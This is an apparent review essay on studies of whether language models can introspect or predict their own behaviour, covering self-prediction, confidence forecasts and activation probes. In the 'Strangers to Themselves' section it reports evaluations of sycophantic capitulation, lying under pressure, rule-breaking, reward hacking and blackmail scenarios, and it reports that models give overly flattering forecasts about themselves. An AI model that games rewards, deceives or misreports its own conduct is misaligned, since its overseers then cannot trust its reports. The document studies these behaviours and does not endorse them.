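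Even if every step of the argument holds, the extra information Llama has could just be its own weights. Llama can use them to compute its answer and then pick out a character, while GPT-4o has to imitate a different network.

### Would a similar model do just as well?

A model that predicts answers by working out what it would say itself will also predict the answers of any model that tends to respond the same way. Suppose three models use this method to predict Llama's answers at temperature 0. Llama is right every time, a closely related model that agrees with Llama on 90% of prompts is right 90% of the time, and a model that agrees with Llama on 40% is right 40% of the time. Llama scores 60 points higher than the third model, even though all three used the same method.

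Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models. A model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so it should predict itself best even without special access to itself. To show such access, it would have to predict itself better than this similarity alone would explain.

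The test covered 21 open models, some nearly identical. The most similar were versions of the same OLMo model trained from different random starting weights. Other pairs were the same model before and after chatbot training, different sizes from one family, or unrelated models.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, one grammatical and one not, in two ways. The direct measure, computed from the model's token probabilities, was the log probability of the first sentence minus that of the second. For the stated measure, they asked a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. They then correlated each model's stated preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model.

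On the 294 pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's stated preferences correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, at most 0.25. They correlated about as strongly with the probabilities of its close relatives. The correlation was significantly lower, by about 0.03, only for unrelated models. Once the researchers accounted for how similar two models' probabilities were, a model's stated preferences correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than expected, and if anything slightly less.

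A second experiment asked models which of two words better continued a text. It used four sets of 1,000 items. Two came from Wikipedia and recent news, and the other two consisted of meaningless sentences and random strings of words, which had no right answer that could lead the models to agree. If a model could access its own preferences, its advantage over other models in predicting its own answers should have been clearest on those last two sets, but Song and colleagues found no advantage on any of the four.

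### How much the null result shows

The grammar experiments challenge Binder and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because the models had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues also found little ability to self-predict in models without this training. Song and colleagues mention this difference and accept that larger or closed models might behave differently.

The questions were also about English rather than about the model. A person asked which of two sentences is better English should give the correct answer, not the sentence they would be more likely to say. If a model does the same, its stated preferences will differ from its probabilities, even if it could report those probabilities when asked. With correlations this low, any small advantage a model had in predicting itself would also be hard to detect.

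The similarity argument applies to Binder and colleagues' design whatever these experiments show. A good test would be to fine-tune a close relative of Llama on Llama's behaviour and see whether it predicts Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, but neither team did this. GPT-4o, a model from another company, is a poor substitute for that relative.

### Guessing the temperature

A second study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025), responds to Comşa and Shanahan's proposal for what should count as introspection. Comşa and Shanahan would call a model's report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. In their example, a model wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged from the sentence whether its temperature setting was high or low.

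Song and colleagues compare this to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else has used on them, and reports a fever. The report is accurate and the fever caused it, but anyone who read the thermometer could say the same. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

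In one experiment, two GPT and two Gemini models wrote sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2, with instructions to be factual, to be "crazy", or neither. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged whether sentences had been written at a low or high temperature, using only sentences from clearly low or clearly high settings. They did no better than chance, and they were no better at judging their own sentences than other models were.

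However, temperature is a poor test of whether a model can observe itself. Software outside the model applies it after the model has computed its probabilities, so it affects the model only through the tokens already chosen, which anyone can read. The experiment shows why the stricter definition is useful, but the models had no private information about their temperature to find.

The definition may also conflict with Song and colleagues' use of Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged self-access. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, a third party with access to Llama could ask it the original question and read the second character of the reply. This takes about as much computation as asking for a forecast and is far more reliable than Llama's forecasts, which were 48.5% accurate. When Song and colleagues discuss temperature, they assume that a third party can prompt the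 model. If the same applies here, Llama's forecasts are not introspection by their definition. Binder and colleagues say that their tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do can run it.

### Modelling oneself and observing one's own processing

The strongest reply to the similarity argument is that if only a near copy of Llama can predict Llama's answers as well as Llama does, Llama still has information that ordinary observers lack. The near copy has that information too, because it has almost the same weights. This reply is consistent with most of the similarity argument, which challenges the further idea that the model is looking inward.

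In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) concludes that models predict their own answers better than other models can, because they have privileged access to the abstractions they have learned. But he does not think this shows any awareness of their own processing. He calls it self-modelling, which means knowing facts of the form "in this situation, I would respond in this way". He reserves "introspection" for access to one's own internal states.

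One of Lindsey's experiments shows what such access might look like. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's processing of the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect. Whether the model accepted the word therefore depended partly on its activations from before the reply, not only on the text.

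A model could observe how it produced an answer only within the same session. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, the prediction and the answer come from separate sessions, so the model can work out the answer again but cannot observe how it did so before. By Lindsey's distinction, any forecast made in a separate session is self-modelling, however accurate it is.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) reach a similar conclusion about Binder and colleagues' results. They set two conditions for introspection in the strong sense: the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce, and the model must represent those states, not merely use them. Self-simulation meets the first condition but not the second. A model that classifies a film review as positive also uses its internal states, and nobody takes this as evidence of introspection.

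Singh and colleagues are also sceptical of another of Lindsey's experiments, in which models reported that someone had planted a "thought" in their activations. Four open models often made the same report when the prompt alone had pushed them towards the concept. The models may have detected something unusual without locating it in their activations. Lindsey himself describes the abilities he found as highly unreliable.

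### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, which tests self-prediction without fine-tuning. In one task, a model reads a creative writing question and predicts, without reasoning, a particular word of the answer it would write at temperature 0. The paper describes this as any of the first ten words, but its appendix mentions only the first three. The difference matters because later words are much harder to predict by self-simulation.

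The other prediction task uses moral dilemmas with two options. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed most. Each model reasoned through each dilemma ten times, giving probabilities for the two options each time, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. In a separate prompt, the model had to predict, without solving the dilemma, what a "future version of yourself" would conclude after reasoning.

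The verdict in this task comes after long reasoning, unlike the one-word answers that models predicted successfully in Binder and colleagues' work. A model might still forecast the verdict by giving its immediate opinion, so Naphade and colleagues also asked for that opinion directly. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned verdicts than its immediate opinions were.

The researchers measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows very large when one gives almost no probability to an option that the other gives a substantial probability. Extreme opinions therefore do badly. Suppose the reasoned verdict is 70% for option A. An immediate opinion of 99% for A has a divergence of 0.78, while a forecast of 50% has a divergence of only 0.08, although it contains no information about which option the model will prefer.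 If the word "predict" merely makes GPT-5.2 more cautious, that alone will bring its forecasts closer to its verdicts. A comparison with a constant forecast of 50% would have helped to show whether this happened.

Across 11 models, Naphade and colleagues report that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). That p-value covers all four tasks in the benchmark, including two that do not involve prediction, so it does not show a significant advantage on either prediction task.

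The published scores suggest that the advantage of self-prediction is small for words and larger for dilemmas. There is a row for each of ten models and one for self-prediction, but no exact explanation of which models predict which. Each model's row most likely shows how well it predicted the other ten. The word scores fit this reading because the self-prediction score of 54.55% is 300 out of 550, or 50 questions for each of 11 models, while the other scores are all whole numbers out of 500.

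| | Models predicting themselves | Average of the ten listed models | Listed models that scored higher than self-prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word of the answer | 54.5% | 52.3% | 6 |
| Verdict on a dilemma | 68.7% | 62.5% | 1 |

If this reading is right, Llama 3.3 70B predicted other models' words with 60.4% accuracy, which is higher than the average accuracy of models predicting their own. A strong general sense of how such answers begin would then help prediction more than being the model that gives them.

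The rivals also had less evidence about the target model than the trained rivals in Binder and colleagues' experiment, because the published prompts contain no examples of the target's behaviour. The researchers did not control for similarity between models. They measured how similar the models' responses were, but only to show that the tasks produced varied answers. On the dilemmas, the two most similar responses had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 is identical, so some models probably had a rival that answered much as they did.

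### Explanations and edited prompts

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies Binder and colleagues' comparison to models' explanations of their own behaviour. Outside models predicted a model's behaviour better when given its own explanation than when given one by a model from another family, even a stronger model. The effect also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering and so lack the advantage that a reasoning model may get from having seen its own reasoning. The same objection about similarity applies to this result, because the other explanations all came from models in different families.

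In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how an edit to a prompt would affect their behaviour. The model sees its original response and must say whether the edit would change what it does. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a function in a short program could return. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 runs when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

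Training improved these predictions, including on new kinds of prompt, but better accuracy alone does not show privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues use the term "self-explanation" without implying that the model introspects. The task resembles Binder and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test, where Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o. In both tasks, the predictor can read the model's first answer and must predict what would change it. A model can't predict this by working out one word, and another model can see a misleading name or a doubtful user just as well.

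A record of a model's past behaviour seems to be at least as useful to another model predicting it as to the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models from their measured histories with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.19 when those models predicted themselves from the same histories.

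## Whether a model's forecast is about itself or about AI models in general

When two models forecast the same behaviour, they may differ in general skill as well as in what they know about the model being predicted. A control that needs only one model avoids this problem. In one session, researchers ask the model how often it would act in a certain way. In another, they give it the same information but ask how often a capable AI agent would act that way.

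Suppose AI models typically give in to a user's objections on 30% of law questions and 10% of physics questions, but one unusual model gives in on 10% of law questions and 30% of physics questions. If that model knows its own habits, it should answer "10% and 30%" about itself and "30% and 10%" about AI models in general. If it answers "30% and 10%" both times, it has only a general idea of how AI models behave. A typical model could use that general idea to forecast its own behavior accurately, so an accurate forecast is evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's behavior better than the model's forecast for AI models in general does.

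### Nine kinds of behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar used this control in *Strangers to Themselves*, published in September 2026. They measured nine kinds of behaviour in 12 model entries. Six entries were small or medium-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered once with reasoning and once without. Eight of the evaluations concern conduct, such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure, or breaking an airline's rules when a customer insists. The ninth measures accuracy on exam questions.

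Each evaluation measures how often a behaviour occurs under several conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to users, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons. The researchers tested 15 ways of forecasting these rates and scored each by the correlation between its forecasts and the measured rates across conditions. A high correlation means that the forecasts tend to be higher where the behaviour is more common, even if they are all too low. A method that gives the same forecast for every condition scores zero.

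Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would give in to users 0% of the time in every subject. When it saw the exact questions first, its forecasts had a correlation of +0.20 with its actual behaviour. The average behaviour of the other models predicted Llama's behaviour better, with a correlation of +0.37.

### More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not

The table gives the average correlations over all models and evaluations.

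| What the forecaster sees | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same rates) |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 (other models' answers about themselves, averaged) |

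With the exact items, the generic question did about as well as the question about the model itself. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.10 in favour of the generic question to 0.03 in favour of the other, so any benefit from asking about the model itself was small.

The two best figures in the last column are weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear. The +0.35 comes from averaging many models' answers, which cancels out individual errors, so the average could beat a single model that knew a little about itself. Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be better than the smaller models at reading a table of past results.

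Blandfort and Pawar ran a fairer version of each comparison. When models forecast from the exact items, their forecasts correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with that of other models. In the second comparison, six models read one another's past results and forecast about as well from another model's record (+0.25) as from their own (+0.24).

Larger models did not clearly predict themselves better than smaller ones. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for frontier models' forecasts about themselves was 0.02 higher than for the smaller models, though the difference could be as large as 0.17 within the margin of error.

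### How much there was to predict

A low correlation can also come from noisy measurements. Suppose a model's true rates vary between exam subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If researchers measure each rate on 20 questions, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 11 points. The variances are 225 and 125, so only 225/350, or 64%, of the measured variance comes from true differences between subjects. A forecaster who knew every true rate would reach a correlation of √0.64 = 0.80, a maximum called the noise ceiling.

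Blandfort and Pawar estimated the ceiling for each model on each evaluation by simulating repeated measurements, and excluded cases where it was below about 0.71. Forecasts based on the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, so noise explains little of their weakness. The researchers also had to exclude cases where a model never misbehaved, because there were no differences to predict. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, for instance, took no harmful action in any of the scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die.

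Self-knowledge can help a model forecast its behaviour only where models behave differently from one another. The researchers estimate the model-specific share of a model's behaviour as 1 − (r/c)², where r is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. For exam accuracy, this share was about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. Even perfect self-knowledge would therefore add almost nothing to what a model could predict about its exam accuracy from general knowledge of AI models.

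For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 0.97, and the forecasts about the model itself had a higher correlation (+0.11) than the generic ones (−0.09). But each correlation is based on only seven conditions, and the generic forecasts did better in the separate data that the researchers used to choose their settings. The forecaster also saw only the opening of what could be a long conversation.

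The evaluation of demographic bias is better evidence. It had 33 conditions, about three quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and both questions gave a correlation of +0.26.

### Whether the generic question really removes the model

A model might answer a question about "AI agents in general" by working out what it would do itself. This seemed likely because the original prompts used "you" to describe the situation, even when the final question was about a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and tested six models again. Forecasts about the model itself and about generic agents scored nearly the same, at +0.07 and +0.06 when the models had only a description, and +0.37 and +0.38 when they had the exact items.

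The two questions produced different answers. Forecasts based on the exact items correlated at only +0.59 between the two third-person versions, so they ranked the conditions differently while being equally accurate. If the differences came from self-knowledge, they should have matched the ways a model's behaviour departs from the average, but the researchers found no such relationship.

A model can still use its own reactions to the items when the prompts are rewritten. In one test, models forecast how a named model would do on exam questions, and their forecasts fitted their own results (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). Reading a question may engage the knowledge a model would use to answer it, whoever the forecast is about. The generic-subject control misses such information because it affects forecasts about the model itself and forecasts about AI models in general alike.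 Comparing each model's forecasts with every model's behaviour should reveal it, but in that comparison the forecasts fitted the model's own behaviour better by only 0.02.

### A more flattering answer

Asking about the model itself, rather than AI agents in general, had a clearer effect on how high the forecasts were. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, forecasts made from a description were 15 percentage points lower for the model itself, and forecasts made from the exact items were 9 points lower. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, forecasts made from a description were 7 points higher for the model itself.

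A model's forecasts about itself are more flattering than its forecasts about AI agents in general, but the general forecasts are not always more accurate. In the reward-hacking evaluation, a model can choose an exam answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points. Forecasts from a description were 2 points too low on average for the model itself, but 31 points too high for AI agents in general. Across all nine evaluations, the average size of the error was 25 points for the model itself and 27 points for AI agents in general.

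The word "you" may also change how the model interprets the question. Models often replied with a policy, such as "I would not", when the researchers wanted a frequency. In one comparison, 72% of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, versus 49% of answers about a generic agent.

Explaining the test more fully made these denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for reward hacking fell from 75% to zero when the prompt explained that this meant picking a wrong answer to earn points.

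### Training that changed the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The habit they chose was how much more often a model agrees with a statement when agreeing means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This varies greatly between models, so general knowledge of AI models is little help in predicting it.

The training changed the models' behaviour as well as the forecasts, so the researchers measured the behaviour again afterwards. The table shows how well the forecasts matched each model's behaviour on 40 categories of question left out of the training.

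| | Before training | After training, compared with new behaviour | After training, compared with old behaviour | Average change in the habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

After training, Qwen's forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. According to the paper's text, Llama's forecasts also partly matched its old behaviour, but the paper's table shows a better match with the new behaviour, so one of the two is probably wrong. Either way, a researcher who compared the forecasts only with the training records would misjudge how well the trained models predicted their own behaviour.

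Better forecasts on other evaluations don't necessarily show greater self-knowledge either. On demographic bias, the trained Llama's forecasts about itself improved by 0.22, but forecasts of Llama based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. The remaining gain of 0.09 might reflect self-knowledge. The corresponding gain for Gemma was 0.29, but neither model improved consistently across the other evaluations.

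Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training used by Binder and colleagues, in which a model learns to predict a property of its reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new categories rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its forecasts of how often it would act in a certain way rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model can work out its reply to one prompt while reading it, but that no single computation contains its rate of behaviour over many situations. They did not look inside the models to test this.

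### Does the more confident model succeed?

A model could also forecast its own success well by knowing which questions AI models find hard, without knowing which ones it would get wrong itself. To separate these two kinds of knowledge, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and separately tested them on the same questions. For each forecast, the model gave a brief explanation and then a yes or no. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, exam subjects, contracts, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming.

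The researchers compared the models in pairs. Suppose there are ten questions on which only Model A predicts its own success, and another ten on which only Model B does. Exactly one of the two models succeeds on ten of these 20 questions. If the successful model is the one that predicted success in eight of those ten cases, the forecasts contain information about how A and B differ. If it is in only five, as expected by chance, they contain no such information, however well both models recognise easy questions.

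Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in success. In the example, suppose the results are symmetrical between the models, and each also succeeds alone on five of the other 80 questions. Tau is then 0.29 if the confident model wins eight of the ten cases, and zero if it wins five. Over all pairs, tau averaged 0.037 on the general-knowledge questions, which would correspond to the confident model winning about 5.4 of the ten cases in the example.

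Even this small correlation could arise without self-knowledge. If model A is generally better than model B and says yes more often, it will tend to be both more confident and more successful. When the researchers included only pairs with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except the easier of the two mathematics sets.

The models' forecasts had a lot in common. On the general-knowledge questions, a single scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in their answers. The scale was only moderately accurate. The correlation between how hard the models expected a question to be and how hard they found it was 0.59, and it fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

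### Why the exception in mathematics disappeared

On the easier mathematics set, the average tau was 0.072, and it stayed about the same for models of similar accuracy. This signal resembled the self-knowledge missing elsewhere, but it came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason. The median tau for those mixed pairs was 0.129, while pairs in which both models or neither had been trained to reason showed no significant relationship.

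The reasoning models had often solved the problem in their explanation before answering yes or no. Solving while estimating also affects other paired-task experiments. Moran and Whiting identified these cases with a program that looked for features including mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases such as "which gives". They had no labelled examples to check the program against, though they say the difference between the two kinds of model was large.

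Models often don't notice their mistakes, which probably explains the lack of a signal between two reasoning models. Both would say yes even if only one solved the problem. Almost all the models were overconfident on this benchmark, which would leave few disagreements to test.

### Several forecasts from the same model

A single yes or no is a crude measure of confidence, so Moran and Whiting also asked selected models for 20 forecasts per question at temperature 1. They used the share of yes answers as each model's confidence and compared it with the average of all the models' single forecasts. They also trained a simple classifier on features of the question and of the model's explanation, such as its length and its use of words like "maybe" and "stuck".

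| AUROC for predicting success | Model's own 20 forecasts | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| Exam subjects, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Contracts, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Harder mathematics, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
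| Scientific programming, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |

The average of all models' forecasts was better than the model's own in six of the seven cases and about equal in the seventh. Averaging usually improves forecasts, and the classifier, unlike the models, had learned from examples marked right or wrong. The results on the contract questions are still striking, because Gemini's own forecasts were no better than chance, while a count of simple features in the question and its explanation predicted Gemini's success fairly well.

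### Models trained to judge their own answers and another's

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict both their own and each other's success on questions from the MMLU exam. The generic question and the pairwise test involved no such training. Given only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%.

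Those two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Llama got 78.3% of the exam right, so a program that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. The AUROCs for two smaller models are more informative because a program that always made the same prediction would score only 0.5.

| AUROC | Question only: Qwen2.5 7B's success | Question only: Llama 3.1 8B's success | Answer in view: Qwen2.5 7B's success | Answer in view: Llama 3.1 8B's success |
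|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by Qwen2.5 7B | 0.720 | 0.703 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Predicted by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.790 | 0.775 |

When the models saw only the question, Llama was slightly better at predicting both models' success. The average AUROC was 0.724 when a model predicted its own success and 0.720 when it predicted the other's. When the models could also see the answer, the averages were 0.783 and 0.797, so they had no advantage in predicting their own success.

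Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B judged its own answers better after training on the results of eight models, including itself, than after training only on its own results (AUROC 0.867 versus 0.835). The broader training used about eight times as many examples, but most of them concerned other models, so the models must share much of what makes an answer likely to be right.

A model's success also depends on settings that its context may not describe. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to save memory changed its overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but 20% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3-8B switched 15%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but a model can't account for the rest in its forecast unless its context describes the settings.

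Karvonen and colleagues found a similar result for behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's response. After training on the same examples, each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it.

### Where a weak signal could hide

Yes-or-no forecasts could hide some self-knowledge. A model with a 60% chance of success and one with a 95% chance may both predict success, and the pairwise test then treats them as equally confident. Moran and Whiting chose this format because models use percentages differently, which would have complicated the comparison. Their 20-forecast check recovers some of the lost detail, but they ran it on only a few models and did not repeat the pairwise test with it.

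Lack of training is another possible explanation, since Binder and colleagues found good self-prediction only after fine-tuning. It can't account for the results of Xiao and colleagues or Karvonen and colleagues, who did train their models. But those models were all open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so larger ones might respond differently to training.

Shared difficulty can also hide a real difference between models. If two models get the same result, right or wrong, on 80% of questions, anything that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's. An outside model can then do well without any information about the target, and a small advantage for self-prediction is easy to miss in an average over all questions.

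In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do. They recorded the activations of three open models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, as the models read questions. They then trained simple classifiers on these activations to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. Over all the questions, a model's own activations had little or no advantage over those of the best other model. On factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own activations predicted its success about 5% better. This advantage appeared for all three models on all three sets of factual questions. In mathematics, there was no advantage even where only one of the two models was right.

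Looking only at disagreements also makes the advantage seem larger than it would be in practice. On those questions, one model is right and the other is wrong, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success leads to the wrong prediction for the target. The result still shows that a model's activations contain some information about what that model knows. But the classifiers made their predictions from activations, and the models did not state any confidence.

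Moran and Whiting's pairwise test also depends on questions where models differ, and they found almost no signal in what the models stated. Models may therefore contain a weak signal about their own factual knowledge that doesn't affect their yes-or-no answers. This is only one possible explanation, because the two studies used different models and questions.

### Which positive results survive

The advantage that Binder and colleagues found is the hardest result to explain as general knowledge of AI models, because the outside models they tested had that knowledge too. A close relative of the model being predicted might still do as well as the model itself. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from that study, it helped a model little in forecasting its own behaviour across many situations.

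On factual questions, Ashuach and colleagues' result agrees with the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia that only one of two models could answer. That comparison also removes the effect of shared difficulty. Both studies suggest a small amount of model-specific information, and extracting it required training in both.

One result gives weak evidence that untrained forecasts are about the model itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's forecasts from the exact items helped predict its behaviour beyond what the average behaviour of other models could predict. The correlation was +0.12 after accounting for that average, and the effect appeared mainly on demographic bias and giving in to users. Some of it may come from a good general reading of the items that the average missed. The advantage on moral dilemmas in Introspect-Bench is also uncertain, because similarity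 between models could explain it.

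## Signals of coming success inside the model

A model may forecast its own success badly because it lacks the information it needs, or because the information is present in its activations but doesn't affect the forecast. Researchers can't tell which from the model's stated answers, but with access to an open model's activations, they can look for the information directly.

### A model that always says yes

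In an extreme case, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although only half of them did. Its answers therefore didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but a simple formula applied to its activations separated them with an AUROC of 0.96.

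Most of this information had reached the model's output. The model always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. When the researchers counted only the wider margins as a yes, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In another task, about where an ant ends up after a long series of moves, both the margin (0.54) and the activations (0.58) were barely better than chance, so there was probably little information to find.

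Before a model answers, its token probabilities can predict failure even when its written confidence ratings do not. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the word defined. Before each attempt, the models rated from 0 to 100 their confidence that they could pick the word from four options. These ratings were no better than chance at predicting whether a model would fail to name the word. When the researchers asked the same question in yes-or-no form, the probability of the token "Yes" did predict failure.

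### How a linear probe works

Villuri and colleagues used a linear probe. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and each layer produces thousands of activations for every token. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on examples with known outcomes, without changing the model, and then test the probe on new examples.

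Suppose a layer had only two activations. They average 3 and 1 on questions the model gets right, and 1 and 2 on questions it gets wrong. One simple method uses the differences between these pairs of averages, 2 and −1, as the weights. A new question with activations of 3 and 2 then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4. The point halfway between the two pairs scores 2.5. The new question scores higher, so it looks more like those the model gets right.

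The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations. A question's score depends on how far its activations lie along that direction.

### Predicting success before the first word

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used this method on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model began to answer. They fitted the probe on trivia questions and tested it on other subjects without refitting.

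They compared the probe with two other forecasts. One was the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would answer correctly. The other came from an outside classifier trained on the same trivia results, whose only input was a numerical representation of the question's text.

| AUROC | Llama 3.3 70B: probe | Stated confidence | Outside classifier | Mistral 7B: probe | Stated confidence | Outside classifier |
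|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.580 | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.570 | 0.846 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.583 | 0.760 | 0.625 | 0.673 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.705 | 0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.568 | 0.645 | 0.558 | 0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.782 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.499 | 0.598 | 0.573 | 0.579 | 0.525 | 0.559 |

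The probe predicted success better than stated confidence did for all six models on all four kinds of factual question. The models' activations therefore contained information about whether they would succeed that their stated forecasts mostly lacked. On simple arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than the probe, so stated forecasts sometimes do include this information.

The comparison favours the probe because the researchers fitted it to graded answers, while the models got no feedback. But about 160 graded trivia questions were enough for good results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

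The trivia results alone are weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the outside classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. Transfer to new subjects is stronger evidence, because the probe beat the classifier for all six models on birth years and cities. But the classifier did not have another language model's activations, and Ashuach and colleagues found that those predict a model's success about as well as its own activations do, except on factual questions where the two models differ. Much of what the probe measures may therefore be how familiar or difficult a question is to language models in general.

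Some models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt specified a fixed answer format. The probe scored these questions lower than those the models answered incorrectly. Mistral 7B's highest-scoring errors were often near misses, such as giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The probe seems to measure something like confidence, which can be high for a slightly wrong answer.

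### Mathematics and long reasoning

On the word problems, the trivia probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models. The models got only 11% to 44% of these problems right, which suggests they answered without writing out their working. A probe fitted to the word problems classified about two thirds of them correctly, compared with half for the trivia probe. The models therefore contained some information about success in mathematics, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

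In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to models' internal activations to predict, before the first word of the answer, whether a model would succeed on mathematics and programming tasks. The probes' AUROC was above 0.7 for several models, but it fell when a model reasoned for longer. The open model gpt-oss-20b solved 86.6% of the mathematics problems at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.0% at its highest, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64.

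A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information is still there but harder to extract with a weighted sum. A simpler explanation for part of the fall may be that when a model reasons at length, more of what decides the outcome happens after the researchers have recorded its activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives an example of information that appears only during an attempt. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to what question difficulty already predicted across questions, but they could still help distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

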